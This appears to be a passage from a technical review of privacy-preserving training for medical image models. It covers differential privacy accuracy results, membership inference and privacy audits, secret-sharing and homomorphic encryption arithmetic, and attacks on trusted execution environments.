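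The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), which here measure how well a model ranks images with a condition above images without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Data and model | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest: ScatterNet | None | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Chest: Wide-ResNet | None | 76.9% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Chest: Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
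| Chest: CLIP-type model | Web | 80.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Retina: ScatterNet | None | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Retina: Wide-ResNet | None | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Retina: Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Retina: CLIP-type model | Web | 65.5% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |

The measured accuracy loss from DP can depend heavily on the baseline. The CLIP-type model on chest X-rays loses nothing measurable at ε = 8, but only because its features are fixed and the small network on top cannot do much better even without noise. ScatterNet loses 1 point compared with its own noise-free version. But a hospital that gave up DP could replace ScatterNet with a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch and reach 87.3%, so without public data the real loss at ε = 8 is nearly 8 points.

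The gap on chest X-rays is smaller for the best published models. Mokhtari and colleagues list 93.7% without DP, compared with 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8 for a differentially private network pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

Of the public datasets used for pre-training, ImageNet helped most on retinal photographs, while the web-trained model did best on chest X-rays at ε = 1 and ε = 3. On the retinal task with ImageNet pre-training, DP lowered accuracy by 4 points at ε = 3 and by 14 at the stricter ε = 1.

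Pre-training did not always help. With only the final layer trained on the private chest X-rays, a Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet scored 75.0% at ε = 1, while a ScatterNet with no public data scored 77.4%. Tang and colleagues' pre-training on random patterns, which had worked well on CIFAR-10, also gave a lower score than ScatterNet on the X-rays, but a higher one on retinal photographs in the same kind of test.

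Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. They contrast De and colleagues' 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1 with the much lower scores of similar networks on two medical tasks. This contrast exaggerates the point because it compares accuracy with AUC, and because the medical tasks are harder even without DP. The ranking of methods also changes from one dataset to the next, which is better evidence for their conclusion. They tested two medical datasets and a few kinds of network, and do not claim that their conclusion holds for the whole field.

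Mokhtari and colleagues write that a web-trained model reached 99.75% zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, without using any of the dataset's training images. This figure is probably an AUC. Their tables list CIFAR-10 results for CLIP models as unexplained pairs such as 99.75 (94.57), where the second number looks like the accuracy. An accuracy of 99.75% would also mean only 25 errors on the test set, half as many as the best model trained on CIFAR-10 without privacy, based on the figure in Zhou and colleagues.

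If the figure is an AUC, it can be compared directly with the same model's zero-shot scores on medical images, which were 59.1% on chest X-rays and 50.7% on retinal photographs. Training on public data had taught the model nearly everything it needed to classify objects such as frogs and trucks, but only a little about chest X-rays and nothing useful about retinal photographs.

### Which published gains hold up?

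Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 methods whose inventors had claimed record results. All 11 gave results consistent with the original papers in the original settings. When Bao and Bindschaedler changed the dataset, the network or the privacy budget, they judged that only seven still delivered the claimed improvement.

The seven methods include large batches, De and colleagues' averaging over altered copies of each image, Tramèr and Boneh's fixed filters, and Tang and colleagues' random patterns. DP-Mix, also among the seven, is Bao's own method, so it would benefit from an independent test. Including a method that fine-tunes a small part of the network also seems generous. It worked on the three datasets its inventors had used, but on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, it scored about 43% when tuning 1% of the main weights, compared with 81% for training only the last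 layer.

One of the four that fell short was a new clipping method. Its inventors had reported 96.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but they had tested it only on powerful pre-trained networks, which made it hard to tell what the clipping contributed. With one such network, Bao and Bindschaedler got 95.1% using the new clipping and 97.3% using ordinary clipping. The 97.3% was an accidental record, which they argue isn't a meaningful advance because it came from choosing a good network.

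Random variation between runs makes small accuracy gains hard to interpret. Accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6% across 500 runs of a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, although only the random numbers differed. The standard deviation was 0.9 points, more than twice DP-MicroAdam's advantage over DP-SGD at the same ε.

Bao and Bindschaedler also simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times, presents the best three runs as a new method, and compares them with three ordinary runs. A common rule of thumb, which checks whether the two averages differ by more than their standard deviations, wrongly indicated an improvement in 36–40% of trials with DP. A paired t-test did so in 15–19%. Both were wrong slightly less often without DP. Picking the best run is also a privacy problem, because the guarantee depends on the noise not being selected.

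Some gains are much too large to be due to chance, but they shrink as the privacy budget tightens. In the CIFAR-10 rerun, De and colleagues' remedies raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points at ε = 8, 3.3 at ε = 1, and 0.2 at ε = 0.1, where the network classified only about a third of images correctly.

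## How much do differentially private models still leak?

A hospital that trains at ε = 8 instead of ε = 1 gets a more accurate model but a weaker privacy guarantee. The definition of differential privacy limits how much a model can leak at each ε. Attacks on real models usually reveal far less leakage than this limit, but it is unclear how much a hospital can rely on that gap.

### What ε allows an attacker

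Take any membership inference attack, and let S be the outcome "the attack flags Jane Smith's X-ray". If the hospital trained on the X-ray, the probability of S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) for that image. If it did not, the probability of S is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition of DP then gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The same reasoning applies to the outcome "the attack does not flag the X-ray":

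1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy A is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. Adding the two inequalities and ignoring δ gives 2A ≤ e^ε · (2 − 2A), so

A ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

If members and non-members are equally likely, pure ε-differential privacy limits the accuracy of a membership inference attack to 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. An older bound by Yeom and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), limits the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate to e^ε − 1. That bound is no use once ε exceeds 0.69, because the difference between two rates can never be more than 1.

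In the worst case, the guarantee at ε = 8 offers very little protection. An attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the hospital had used the X-ray could end up 97% sure, compared with 2.7% at ε = 1. The guarantee still limits the attacker somewhat at extremely low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, for example, the true positive rate cannot exceed 3%.

DP-SGD leaks less than this worst case because its Gaussian noise makes very large privacy losses rare. If every image takes part in every step, the strongest possible attack amounts to distinguishing two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means μ apart. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give a formula relating μ to ε and δ. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 1.7, which gives much lower limits than the worst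 case.

| ε | Highest accuracy, any DP method | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, any DP method | Highest accuracy, Gaussian noise | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% | 55% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.0% | 64% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 80% | 8% |

Random batches change the Gaussian figures somewhat, but the contrast between a large ε and weak attacks comes partly from summarising a whole curve in two numbers.

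### Attacks on models trained with DP

In *DPMLBench*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attacked models trained with twelve differentially private methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The privacy budgets ranged from ε = 0.2 to ε = 1,000. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the AUC of a black-box attack in brackets (0.5 is random guessing).

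| Network | Ordinary training | Clipping without noise | DP-SGD, ε = 1,000 | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 69.2% (0.78) | 58.0% (0.52) | 60.4% (0.53) | 58.2% (0.52) |
| ResNet | 69.7% (0.65) | 57.4% (0.54) | 65.9% (0.53) | 53.8% (0.51) |
| InceptionNet | 83.7% (0.71) | 72.8% (0.58) | 69.4% (0.52) | 58.0% (0.51) |
| VGG | 71.4% (0.78) | 67.7% (0.59) | 64.7% (0.52) | 10.4% (0.50) |

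At ε = 1,000 the guarantee is meaningless, yet the attack did little better than guessing. Clipping alone provided much of the protection, though it gives no guarantee. Wei and colleagues suspect that clipping works by reducing overfitting.

AUC is an average over images, so a low value can hide a few that are badly exposed. Some of the models had also learned little that could leak. VGG at ε = 8, for example, was no more accurate than random guessing. On MNIST, the attacks failed even against models trained without DP, so those results can't be used to judge DP.

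In *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (2020), Bernau, Grassal and colleagues used attacks to compare local DP, which adds noise to the records, with central DP, which adds noise to the gradients. They tested data on shopping, social networks, faces and hospital stays. Their white-box attacker already knew half of the training records. The two kinds of DP gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and attack AUC, although local DP needed a far larger ε. Which kind did better depended on the dataset and the attack.

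Their result shows that the same ε can give very different protection in practice under local and central DP. Bernau and colleagues go further and call local DP "a sound alternative" for deep learning. That conclusion holds only if future attacks are not much stronger than the two they used, because a large local ε guarantees very little. For images, their local method also needs a limit on how different two pictures can be and still count as neighbours. They note that counting every possible picture as a neighbour would turn the protected picture into random black and white.

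### Protecting only the labels

Label DP is a weaker guarantee, in which neighbouring datasets differ only in one example's label. It treats the diagnosis as secret and the X-ray as public, whereas Rao and colleagues assume the reverse.

Wei and colleagues found that two label-DP methods reduced accuracy much less than standard DP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, a ResNet trained with one of them reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the baseline without privacy. The method can beat the baseline because it also uses mixup, which blends pairs of training images and helps a network generalise.

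However, both methods resisted membership inference less well than standard DP, as expected, since they leave the images unprotected. An attacker might confirm that the hospital used Jane Smith's X-ray even if the model did not reveal her recorded diagnosis. Wei and colleagues recommend label DP only where membership inference is not a concern.

### Heuristic defences and the most vulnerable images

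Because DP reduces accuracy, researchers have proposed many defences that offer no guarantee but seem to resist attacks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that the usual tests of these defences miss the people at greatest risk. They imagine a "defence" that protects everyone except one person, whose membership in the training data it reveals. On a large dataset it would pass the usual tests, because one exposed person barely changes the average result.

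Real networks also expose some images far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a random half of the data, to measure how well the likelihood-ratio attack worked on each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true-positive rate was about 4% across the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

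Training thousands of networks for every defence would be impractical, so they planted 500 canaries, test images chosen to be as vulnerable as the worst real ones. This needed only 64 networks per defence. They also adapted the attacks and canaries to the way each of the five defences works:

- HAMP hides the model's true confidence. The attackers ignored confidence and checked whether the model still gave the right label when they shifted or mirrored the image.
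- SELENA trains the final model on each image using predictions from teachers that never saw that image. But a teacher may have seen a near-copy with the wrong label. When the canaries were mislabelled images with duplicates, the TPR rose from 13.8% to 52.7%.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images. It looked like one of the safest defences on average, but its TPR on mislabelled canaries was 72.2%.

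The other two defences, RelaxLoss and self-supervised learning, also leaked heavily. Aerni and colleagues then treated DP-SGD as a heuristic defence, tuning it for accuracy and accepting an ε too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. At 91% accuracy, DP-SGD's ε was above 10⁸, but defences with similar accuracy had a TPR at least 5.5 times as high as DP-SGD's. At 88% accuracy, its ε was above 3,000, and even HAMP, the best of the five other defences, leaked ten times as much.

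This makes DP-SGD with very little noise a better choice than any of the five defences, at least on CIFAR-10, the only dataset tested. But at such a large ε, its protection is as heuristic as theirs. DP-SGD also stopped working well when Aerni and colleagues raised accuracy to around 92%.

### How an audit puts a lower bound on ε

A privacy proof gives an upper bound on ε. An audit attacks the training method to find a lower bound. The simplest kind works as follows:

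1. Choose a canary that should be easy to detect, such as a blank or mislabelled image.
2. Train many models with the canary in the data and the same number without it.
3. Measure each model's loss on the canary, and guess "trained with it" when the loss is below a threshold.
4. Work out the smallest ε that could produce the observed true and false positive rates.

Rearranging the first inequality gives ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR). Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without, and the attack flags 60 of the first group and 2 of the second. The TPR is then 30% and the FPR 1%, which suggests an ε of at least ln 30, or 3.4. After allowing for chance, the auditor can be confident only that the TPR is above about 23.7% and the FPR below about 3.6%, which lowers the bound to 1.9.

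Auditors need many models to confirm a large ε. With k models in each group, the smallest non-zero FPR an auditor can observe is 1/k, so the estimate cannot exceed about ln k. Confirming ε = 8 this way would take about 3,000 models in each group, and more to allow for sampling error. Auditors therefore often assume that the privacy curve has the Gaussian shape described above, which lets them extrapolate from fewer models.

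The table shows audits of small networks trained at ε = 10, where the attacker sees only the finished model. The last two rows come from *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026).

| Audit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, ordinary starting weights | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, worst-case starting weights | 6.48 | 4.96 |
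| Modi and colleagues, mislabelled canary | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Modi and colleagues, canary built from the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 2.93 |

DP-SGD's proof holds for any starting weights, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose weights that made the canary stand out. They first trained the network without privacy on similar images, so that ordinary images produced small gradients and the canary produced a large one.

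These estimates may overstate what the audits have established. Modi and colleagues point out that auditors commonly choose the threshold using the same models they use to measure the attack, which makes a lucky result look like leakage. Modi and colleagues used separate models for the two steps and often got bounds 3 to 10 times weaker. They also prove that the Gaussian assumption can fail when batches are random or when the attacker sees only the last model.

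Recent auditing methods need much less computation. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how an auditor can use a single training run, randomly choosing whether to include each of many canaries in the training data and then guessing which ones the model trained on. By the accuracy limit above, the share of correct guesses should be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) on average. If 95 out of 100 guesses are right, ε is probably at least 2.2. One-run audits can give looser bounds than audits that train the model repeatedly. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports better estimates from combining the canaries' signals throughout training.

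### Are weak guarantees enough in practice?

When auditors can insert their own gradients and watch every step of DP-SGD, their lower bounds come within about 30% of the proved ε, according to Modi and colleagues, so a loose proof explains little of the gap. Most of it appears when the attacker has to use real images and sees only the finished model. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports a lower bound of only about 1.6 for a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8, and lower values for less accurate networks.

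One explanation is that finished models are more private than the usual proof shows. That proof assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model, but a hospital can easily keep those secret. Researchers have proved stronger guarantees for cases where the intermediate models are secret and the loss is bowl-shaped, but neural networks don't have such a loss. If similar guarantees hold for neural networks, a hospital could train at ε = 8 and get much stronger protection than the usual proof shows.

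The other explanation is that attackers have not yet found the best method. Changing only the starting weights raised the CIFAR-10 estimate from 0.69 to 4.96, so the lower figure came from a weak audit. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a small language model trained with very little DP noise, and found that new canaries revealed memorisation that older ones missed.

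Modi and colleagues' own defence repeatedly discards the images with the largest gradients in each class during DP-SGD, removing up to a tenth of the training set. They prove that this doesn't weaken the guarantee. At ε = 10, it lowered the audit estimate to almost zero in several tests, usually reducing accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. An attempt to design an image that would evade the filter failed, but an attacker able to insert gradients directly could exploit the filter to increase the leakage. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered models are more private than the theory predicts or the audits miss some of the leakage, and it is hard to tell which.

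The filter also discards unusual images, which a hospital may especially need. In a test on coloured digits, 0.5% of each class had the less common colour, and the filter removed all of those images.

Relying on a weak guarantee is easiest to justify for a model trained from scratch and released only in its final form. It is much harder to justify for a pre-trained network with only its last layer trained privately, a common way to get high accuracy. Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited such a network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 and estimated an effective ε of 8.30 with worst-case starting weights and 7.69 with ordinary ones. Even if their statistical assumptions inflate these figures, the network is unlikely to be much more private than its guarantee. A proved ε, unlike an audit's estimate, also covers future attacks, which matters because a hospital can't recall a published model.

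### What the guarantee leaves out

DP does not hide facts about groups. If most of a hospital's X-rays come from miners with damaged lungs, an attacker may be able to infer this from the model at any useful ε. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) cites the argument that inferring such attributes is the whole purpose of statistical learning and should not count as a privacy violation. If the hospital still considers the makeup of its patient population confidential, it needs some other protection.

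For a patient with k X-rays, a guarantee of ε per image weakens to kε, and δ suffers even more, rising to

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

For ten X-rays at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 10 and δ = 0.13, which is practically no guarantee. The actual loss under Gaussian noise is smaller, but the hospital would need to calculate it separately. Near-copies of one patient's image cause the same problem, even if the hospital files them under different names.

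Finally, the proof applies to the algorithm as written, and the software may not follow it exactly. Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite several implementations of DP-SGD with bugs that broke the guarantee. Modi and colleagues note that developers still commonly shuffle the images, as Abadi and colleagues did, but report the ε for independent sampling.

An audit exposes an error when its lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value, but weak audits miss many errors. If a bug raised the true ε from the claimed 1 to 3, an audit with a lower bound of only 0.5 would not reveal it.

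## How can a model be trained on data that stay encrypted?

Encrypted training hides the X-rays from a cloud operator by doing the arithmetic of SGD on numbers the operator cannot read. Most of that arithmetic is addition and multiplication, but training also needs harder operations, such as testing whether a number is positive.

*Wildest Dreams* (Khan, Budzys and colleagues, 2024) traces multi-party computation (MPC) to Andrew Yao's work on calculations between two parties, and fully homomorphic encryption to a scheme that Craig Gentry proposed in 2009. MPC is already used for simpler statistics, including in a study of pay gaps among 112,600 employees in the Boston area.

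A secure method has to hide the weights, the gradients and all intermediate values, as well as the training images. Two earlier systems, CryptoNN and FENet, use functional encryption, which lets a cloud server decrypt the result of one chosen calculation without decrypting the data. The server obtains the values of the network's first layer this way and does the rest of the training unencrypted. But each of those values is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the server knows the weights. If the layer has at least as many neurons as the image has pixels, the server can usually solve for every pixel. *Functional Encryption in Secure Neural Network Training* (Ioniță and Ioniță, 2025) showed that even a smaller layer gives away information about CIFAR-10 images.

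### Splitting a pixel into random shares

In MPC, the hospital splits each number between servers run by different organisations. Suppose there are two servers, A and B, and numbers wrap around from 99 to 0. To share a pixel of brightness 37, the hospital draws a random number, say 81, and sends it to A. It sends 56 to B, because 81 + 56 = 137, which wraps around to 37.

Neither share on its own reveals anything about the pixel. A's share is a random number that the hospital chose without looking at the pixel. B's share does depend on the pixel, but it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. If the pixel had been 10, B would still have received 56 if A's share had been 54, and the hospital was as likely to choose 54 as 81. B therefore cannot work out the pixel from its share, even with unlimited computing power.

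The servers can add shared numbers without communicating. Suppose a second pixel, 20, has the shares 45 and 75. A adds 81 and 45 to get 26, B adds 56 and 75 to get 31, and 26 + 31 = 57, the sum of the two pixels. Multiplying by a public number also needs no communication, because each server multiplies its own share. Real systems work the same way with much larger numbers, typically wrapping around at 2⁶⁴.

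### Multiplying two secret numbers

Training multiplies pixels by weights, and the weights must also be secret because they are learned from the X-rays. Suppose a pixel is split into shares 81 and 56, and a weight of 2 into shares 91 and 11, which add to 2 modulo 100. One server holds 81 and 91, and the other holds 56 and 11. The product (81 + 56) × (91 + 11) includes 81 × 11 and 56 × 91, and neither server can compute these terms alone because it holds only one factor of each.

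The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Someone prepares the triple in advance and splits it between the servers.

| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel x | 37 | 81 | 56 |
| Weight w | 2 | 91 | 11 |
| a | 58 | 70 | 88 |
| b | 29 | 9 | 20 |
| c = a · b | 82 | 61 | 21 |

The servers subtract their shares and tell each other the results, which gives them d = x − a = 79 and e = w − b = 73. Since x = a + d and w = b + e,

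x · w = c + d · b + e · a + d · e

The servers now know d and e, so each can work out its share of the right-hand side alone. Only A adds d · e. A gets 49 and B gets 25, which add up to 74, or 37 × 2.

Revealing d and e is safe because neither server knows a or b, so d and e look random. The servers must use a new triple each time, because subtracting the same a from two pixels would reveal how much the pixels differ.

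*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted dealer to prepare the triples. The dealer never sees any data, but a dealer who told A the value of a would reveal the pixel, since x = a + d. The servers can make the triples without a dealer by using homomorphic encryption, but this takes more computation.

Comparisons are harder than multiplications, and neural networks need them for the activation function between layers. This is most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose that 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If A's share is 81, it is consistent with both 37 and −37, because B's share could be 56 or 82 respectively. To find the sign, the servers have to convert their shares into shared bits and add them with carries, which takes several rounds of messages. They then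 multiply the number by the resulting secret bit, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

Keller and Sun estimate that a comparison takes roughly 10 times as much work as multiplying two whole numbers, and a division or an exponential roughly 100 times as much.

### When servers collude or cheat

If A and B combine their shares, they can read every pixel. With more servers, designers can choose how many may collude before the protection fails. An honest-majority protocol requires more than half of the servers to follow the protocol and keep what they see to themselves. A dishonest-majority protocol can protect the data even if only one server is honest. Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021), in *CrypTen*, prove that their software does this, provided that every server follows the protocol, including those that collude.

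Honest-majority protocols need less work because each server can hold more of the data. With three servers, the hospital can split 37 into 81, 30 and 26 and give each server a different two of the three shares. The product of two shared numbers then has nine terms, and for every term at least one server holds both factors. The servers can therefore multiply with a short exchange of masked results and no triples. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to train image classifiers. But any two servers together hold all three shares, so the method protects against only one curious server.

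To catch a server that sends false values, the SPDZ family of protocols gives the servers shares of a check value k · x for every secret x. No server knows k, so a server that adds 1 to x can only guess the amount, k, that it must add to the check value.

Keller and Sun calculated how much data the servers exchange to compute one exponential under different kinds of protection, assuming one server is dishonest.

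| | The dishonest server follows the protocol | The dishonest server may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers | 16 kilobits | 323 kilobits |
| Two servers | 813 kilobits | 121,747 kilobits |

The strongest protection in the table takes about 7,600 times as much communication as the weakest. Khan and colleagues note that researchers studying encrypted training mostly assume that the servers follow the protocol.

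### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

Homomorphic encryption (HE) needs only one server, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on two companies staying independent. The hospital encrypts its X-rays, keeps the secret key, and sends the ciphertexts to the cloud. Most recent work on encrypted neural networks uses the CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song) scheme, which works with decimals and gives results with a small error.

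A toy version shows the idea. Numbers wrap around at 1,000,000, and the secret key is s = 17. To encrypt a brightness of 0.5, the hospital multiplies it by 1,000 and adds a little random noise, say 2, to get 502. It then picks a random number a = 4,321 and calculates

b = 502 − a · s = 502 − 73,457, which wraps around to 927,045

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). To decrypt it, the hospital calculates b + a · s, which gives 502 again, and divides by 1,000 to get 0.502.

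The noise protects the key by making every equation slightly wrong. Without it, anyone who could guess one pixel, such as a black corner, could solve the equation for s. A key of 17 would still be easy to find by trial and error, but real keys have tens of thousands of entries, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover a key that long from slightly wrong equations.

To add two encrypted numbers, the cloud adds their ciphertexts part by part, which also adds their noise. If the second number is 0.25, stored as 249 after noise of −1, the sum decrypts to 751, which represents 0.751.

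To multiply the two encrypted numbers, the cloud expands the product (b + a · s)(b′ + a′ · s). This produces a term with s², which the cloud removes using an extra public key from the hospital. The result decrypts to 502 × 249 = 124,998. Both numbers had been multiplied by 1,000, so dividing by 1,000,000 gives 0.124998, close to the correct 0.125.

The cloud then divides by 1,000 to return to the original scale, leaving about 125. This also shrinks the range, so numbers now wrap around at 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. Another multiplication would give 125 × 125 = 15,625, which is too large for the new range. The toy ciphertext had one "level", meaning it allowed only one such multiplication.

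Real ciphertexts start with more levels, often 20 to 30. A calculation needs as many levels as its multiplicative depth, which is the length of the longest chain of multiplications that depend on one another. For example, ((x · y) · z) · w has a depth of 3, while (x · y) · (z · w) gives the same answer with a depth of 2. Greater depth requires larger ciphertexts, which slow every operation.

### Packing and refreshing ciphertexts

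CKKS packs many numbers into the slots of one ciphertext, because encrypting every pixel separately would be very wasteful. One addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) uses ciphertexts with 32,768 slots for its smallest network.

A neuron also needs the sum of many slots, which the cloud computes by rotating a copy of the ciphertext and adding it to the original. Rotating (1, 2, 3, 4) by two places gives (3, 4, 1, 2), and adding the two gives (4, 6, 4, 6). Rotating that result by one place and adding again gives (10, 10, 10, 10). Summing 256 slots takes only eight rotations, but rotations are slow. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) say in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* that rotations account for more than half the computation in running an encrypted network.

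Training takes far more multiplications than a ciphertext's levels allow. After each step, the cloud could send the weights back to the hospital to decrypt and re-encrypt, but the hospital would have to stay online throughout training. In Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, the cloud refreshes a ciphertext itself by running the decryption formula on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key.

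In the toy example, the cloud treats the used-up ciphertext as if numbers wrapped around at 1,000,000 again. The ciphertext now decrypts to 125 plus some unknown multiple of 1,000, such as 4,125. The cloud has to remove the 4,000 without seeing it, using only additions and multiplications. CKKS does this with a polynomial that approximates a sine wave, because sine waves repeat at regular intervals, as remainders do. Evaluating the polynomial also uses up levels, so bootstrapping must restore more levels than it consumes. Unlike in some other schemes, bootstrapping in CKKS does not remove the accumulated noise.

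### The noise in a ciphertext is not differential privacy

CKKS noise gives no differential privacy guarantee. It is a by-product of protecting the key, and its size does not depend on how much one X-ray can change the model. The scheme also does not clip the gradients. Designers try to keep the noise too small to affect the result, whereas differential privacy needs noise large enough to hide one person's influence.

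Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network on encrypted MNIST images and compared it with one trained the same way on unencrypted images. No weight or bias differed by more than 0.007 between the two networks. Mihara states that the system does not provide differential privacy or protect against inference from the decrypted model.

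The noise that remains after decryption can help reveal the key. In the toy example, anyone with the ciphertext (4,321, 927,045) and the exact result 502 can calculate that the key is 17. Real CKKS has a similar weakness, so a hospital that wants to publish a decrypted model should first add extra noise to it. This noise is meant to protect the key and does not make the training private.

### One training step in ReBoot

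ReBoot trains a network on encrypted images without help from the hospital between steps. Its networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. The smallest has 196 inputs, for MNIST images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and one hidden layer of 32 neurons.

The hospital encrypts each image x and its label Y, a list with 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The cloud holds the encrypted weights W of the hidden layer and V of the classifier that follows it. One step goes as follows:

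| Stage | Calculation | Levels used |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | Z = W · x | 1 |
| Activation | A = Z² + Z | 1 |
| Classifier | P = V · A | 2 |
| Error | E = P − Y | 0 |
| Error passed back through the classifier | Vᵀ · E | 1 |
| Error passed back through the activation | multiply by 1 + 2Z | 1 |
| Gradients and weight update | new W and V | 2 |

The classifier uses two levels because the rotations leave unwanted sums in some slots, which the cloud clears by multiplying them by 0. The gradient for each weight is the error that reaches its neuron multiplied by the weight's input. After the update, the cloud bootstraps the weights and starts the next step. Each step uses 8 levels and bootstrapping uses another 16, so the ciphertexts need 24 levels.

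(For the activation stage, Pirillo and Colombo's paper gives 1 plus twice the incoming error, instead of the error times 1 + 2Z. This is presumably a misprint, since it would change the weights even when the error was zero.)

In ordinary training, the error passes back from the last layer to the first, so the first layer's update depends on a chain of multiplications that runs through the whole network and back. ReBoot shortens this chain by giving every hidden layer its own small classifier, which predicts the digit and calculates a local error. That error passes back only through the classifier and the layer it is attached to, which takes 4 or 5 levels however deep the network is. By Pirillo and Colombo's formula, this is 2 fewer levels than ordinary training takes with two hidden layers, and 22 fewer with ten.

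A layer trained on local errors learns features that help its own classifier, but gets no information about which features would help later layers. The hospital can discard the extra classifiers after training.

Pirillo and Colombo chose ReBoot's encryption settings so that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ operations, the usual standard. Mihara estimates about 2¹²¹·⁵ operations for the settings in the released software, some 90 times fewer. That is still far beyond any real computer, and the attack would also need an impossible amount of memory. Meeting the standard would require different settings, which could make ReBoot slower.

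### Decrypting inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the X-rays only inside the processor. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips, using a key that stays inside the processor, so someone who controls the operating system should see only ciphertext. Training inside the TEE uses ordinary arithmetic, so the hospital can keep its usual network and activation functions.

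Before the hospital sends the key that decrypts its X-rays, it must check that the remote computer has a TEE and is running the agreed program. This check is called remote attestation. The processor creates and signs a report containing a fingerprint of the program, and the hospital verifies the signature using a certificate from the chip maker. The hospital therefore has to trust the chip maker to have designed the hardware well and to certify only genuine processors.

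*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this system that became public in October 2025. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. Their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The attack exploits deterministic memory encryption, a design choice that lets servers encrypt much more memory. The same data written to the same place always produce the same ciphertext, a kind of weakness that Goldwasser and Micali had made encryption random to avoid. By recognising repeated ciphertexts, Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from an Intel processor that counted as fully up to date. They could then forge reports for programs running outside any TEE. They also extracted keys from AMD's protected environment and passed Nvidia's attestation check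 while running programs without protection. A hospital that believed a forged report would send its key to the attacker.

SecurityWeek points out that the attack requires physical access to the server, so a remote hacker could not carry it out, but the cloud company that owns the server could. Intel and AMD say that their TEEs are not meant to stop such attacks, and Intel has said that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack came a few weeks after two others.

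A TEE therefore gives better protection against an intruder who takes over the cloud's software than against a cloud company willing to tamper with its own machines. Some services now also check that the processor is in a known, secure data centre, which makes forged reports less useful but again requires trusting the data centre.

### Where accuracy could be lost

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can lose accuracy by rounding numbers to a fixed precision. If two numbers each have 16 binary digits after the point, their product has 32, so the servers must cut off the last 16. In the fastest method, each server shortens its own share, which can make the last digit of the result wrong. *SecONNds* (2025), which presents a system for encrypted predictions, uses a similar method and cites earlier findings that neural networks tolerate this error well. Shortening the shares separately also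 has a small chance of causing a much larger error when a number is close to the limit of the range.

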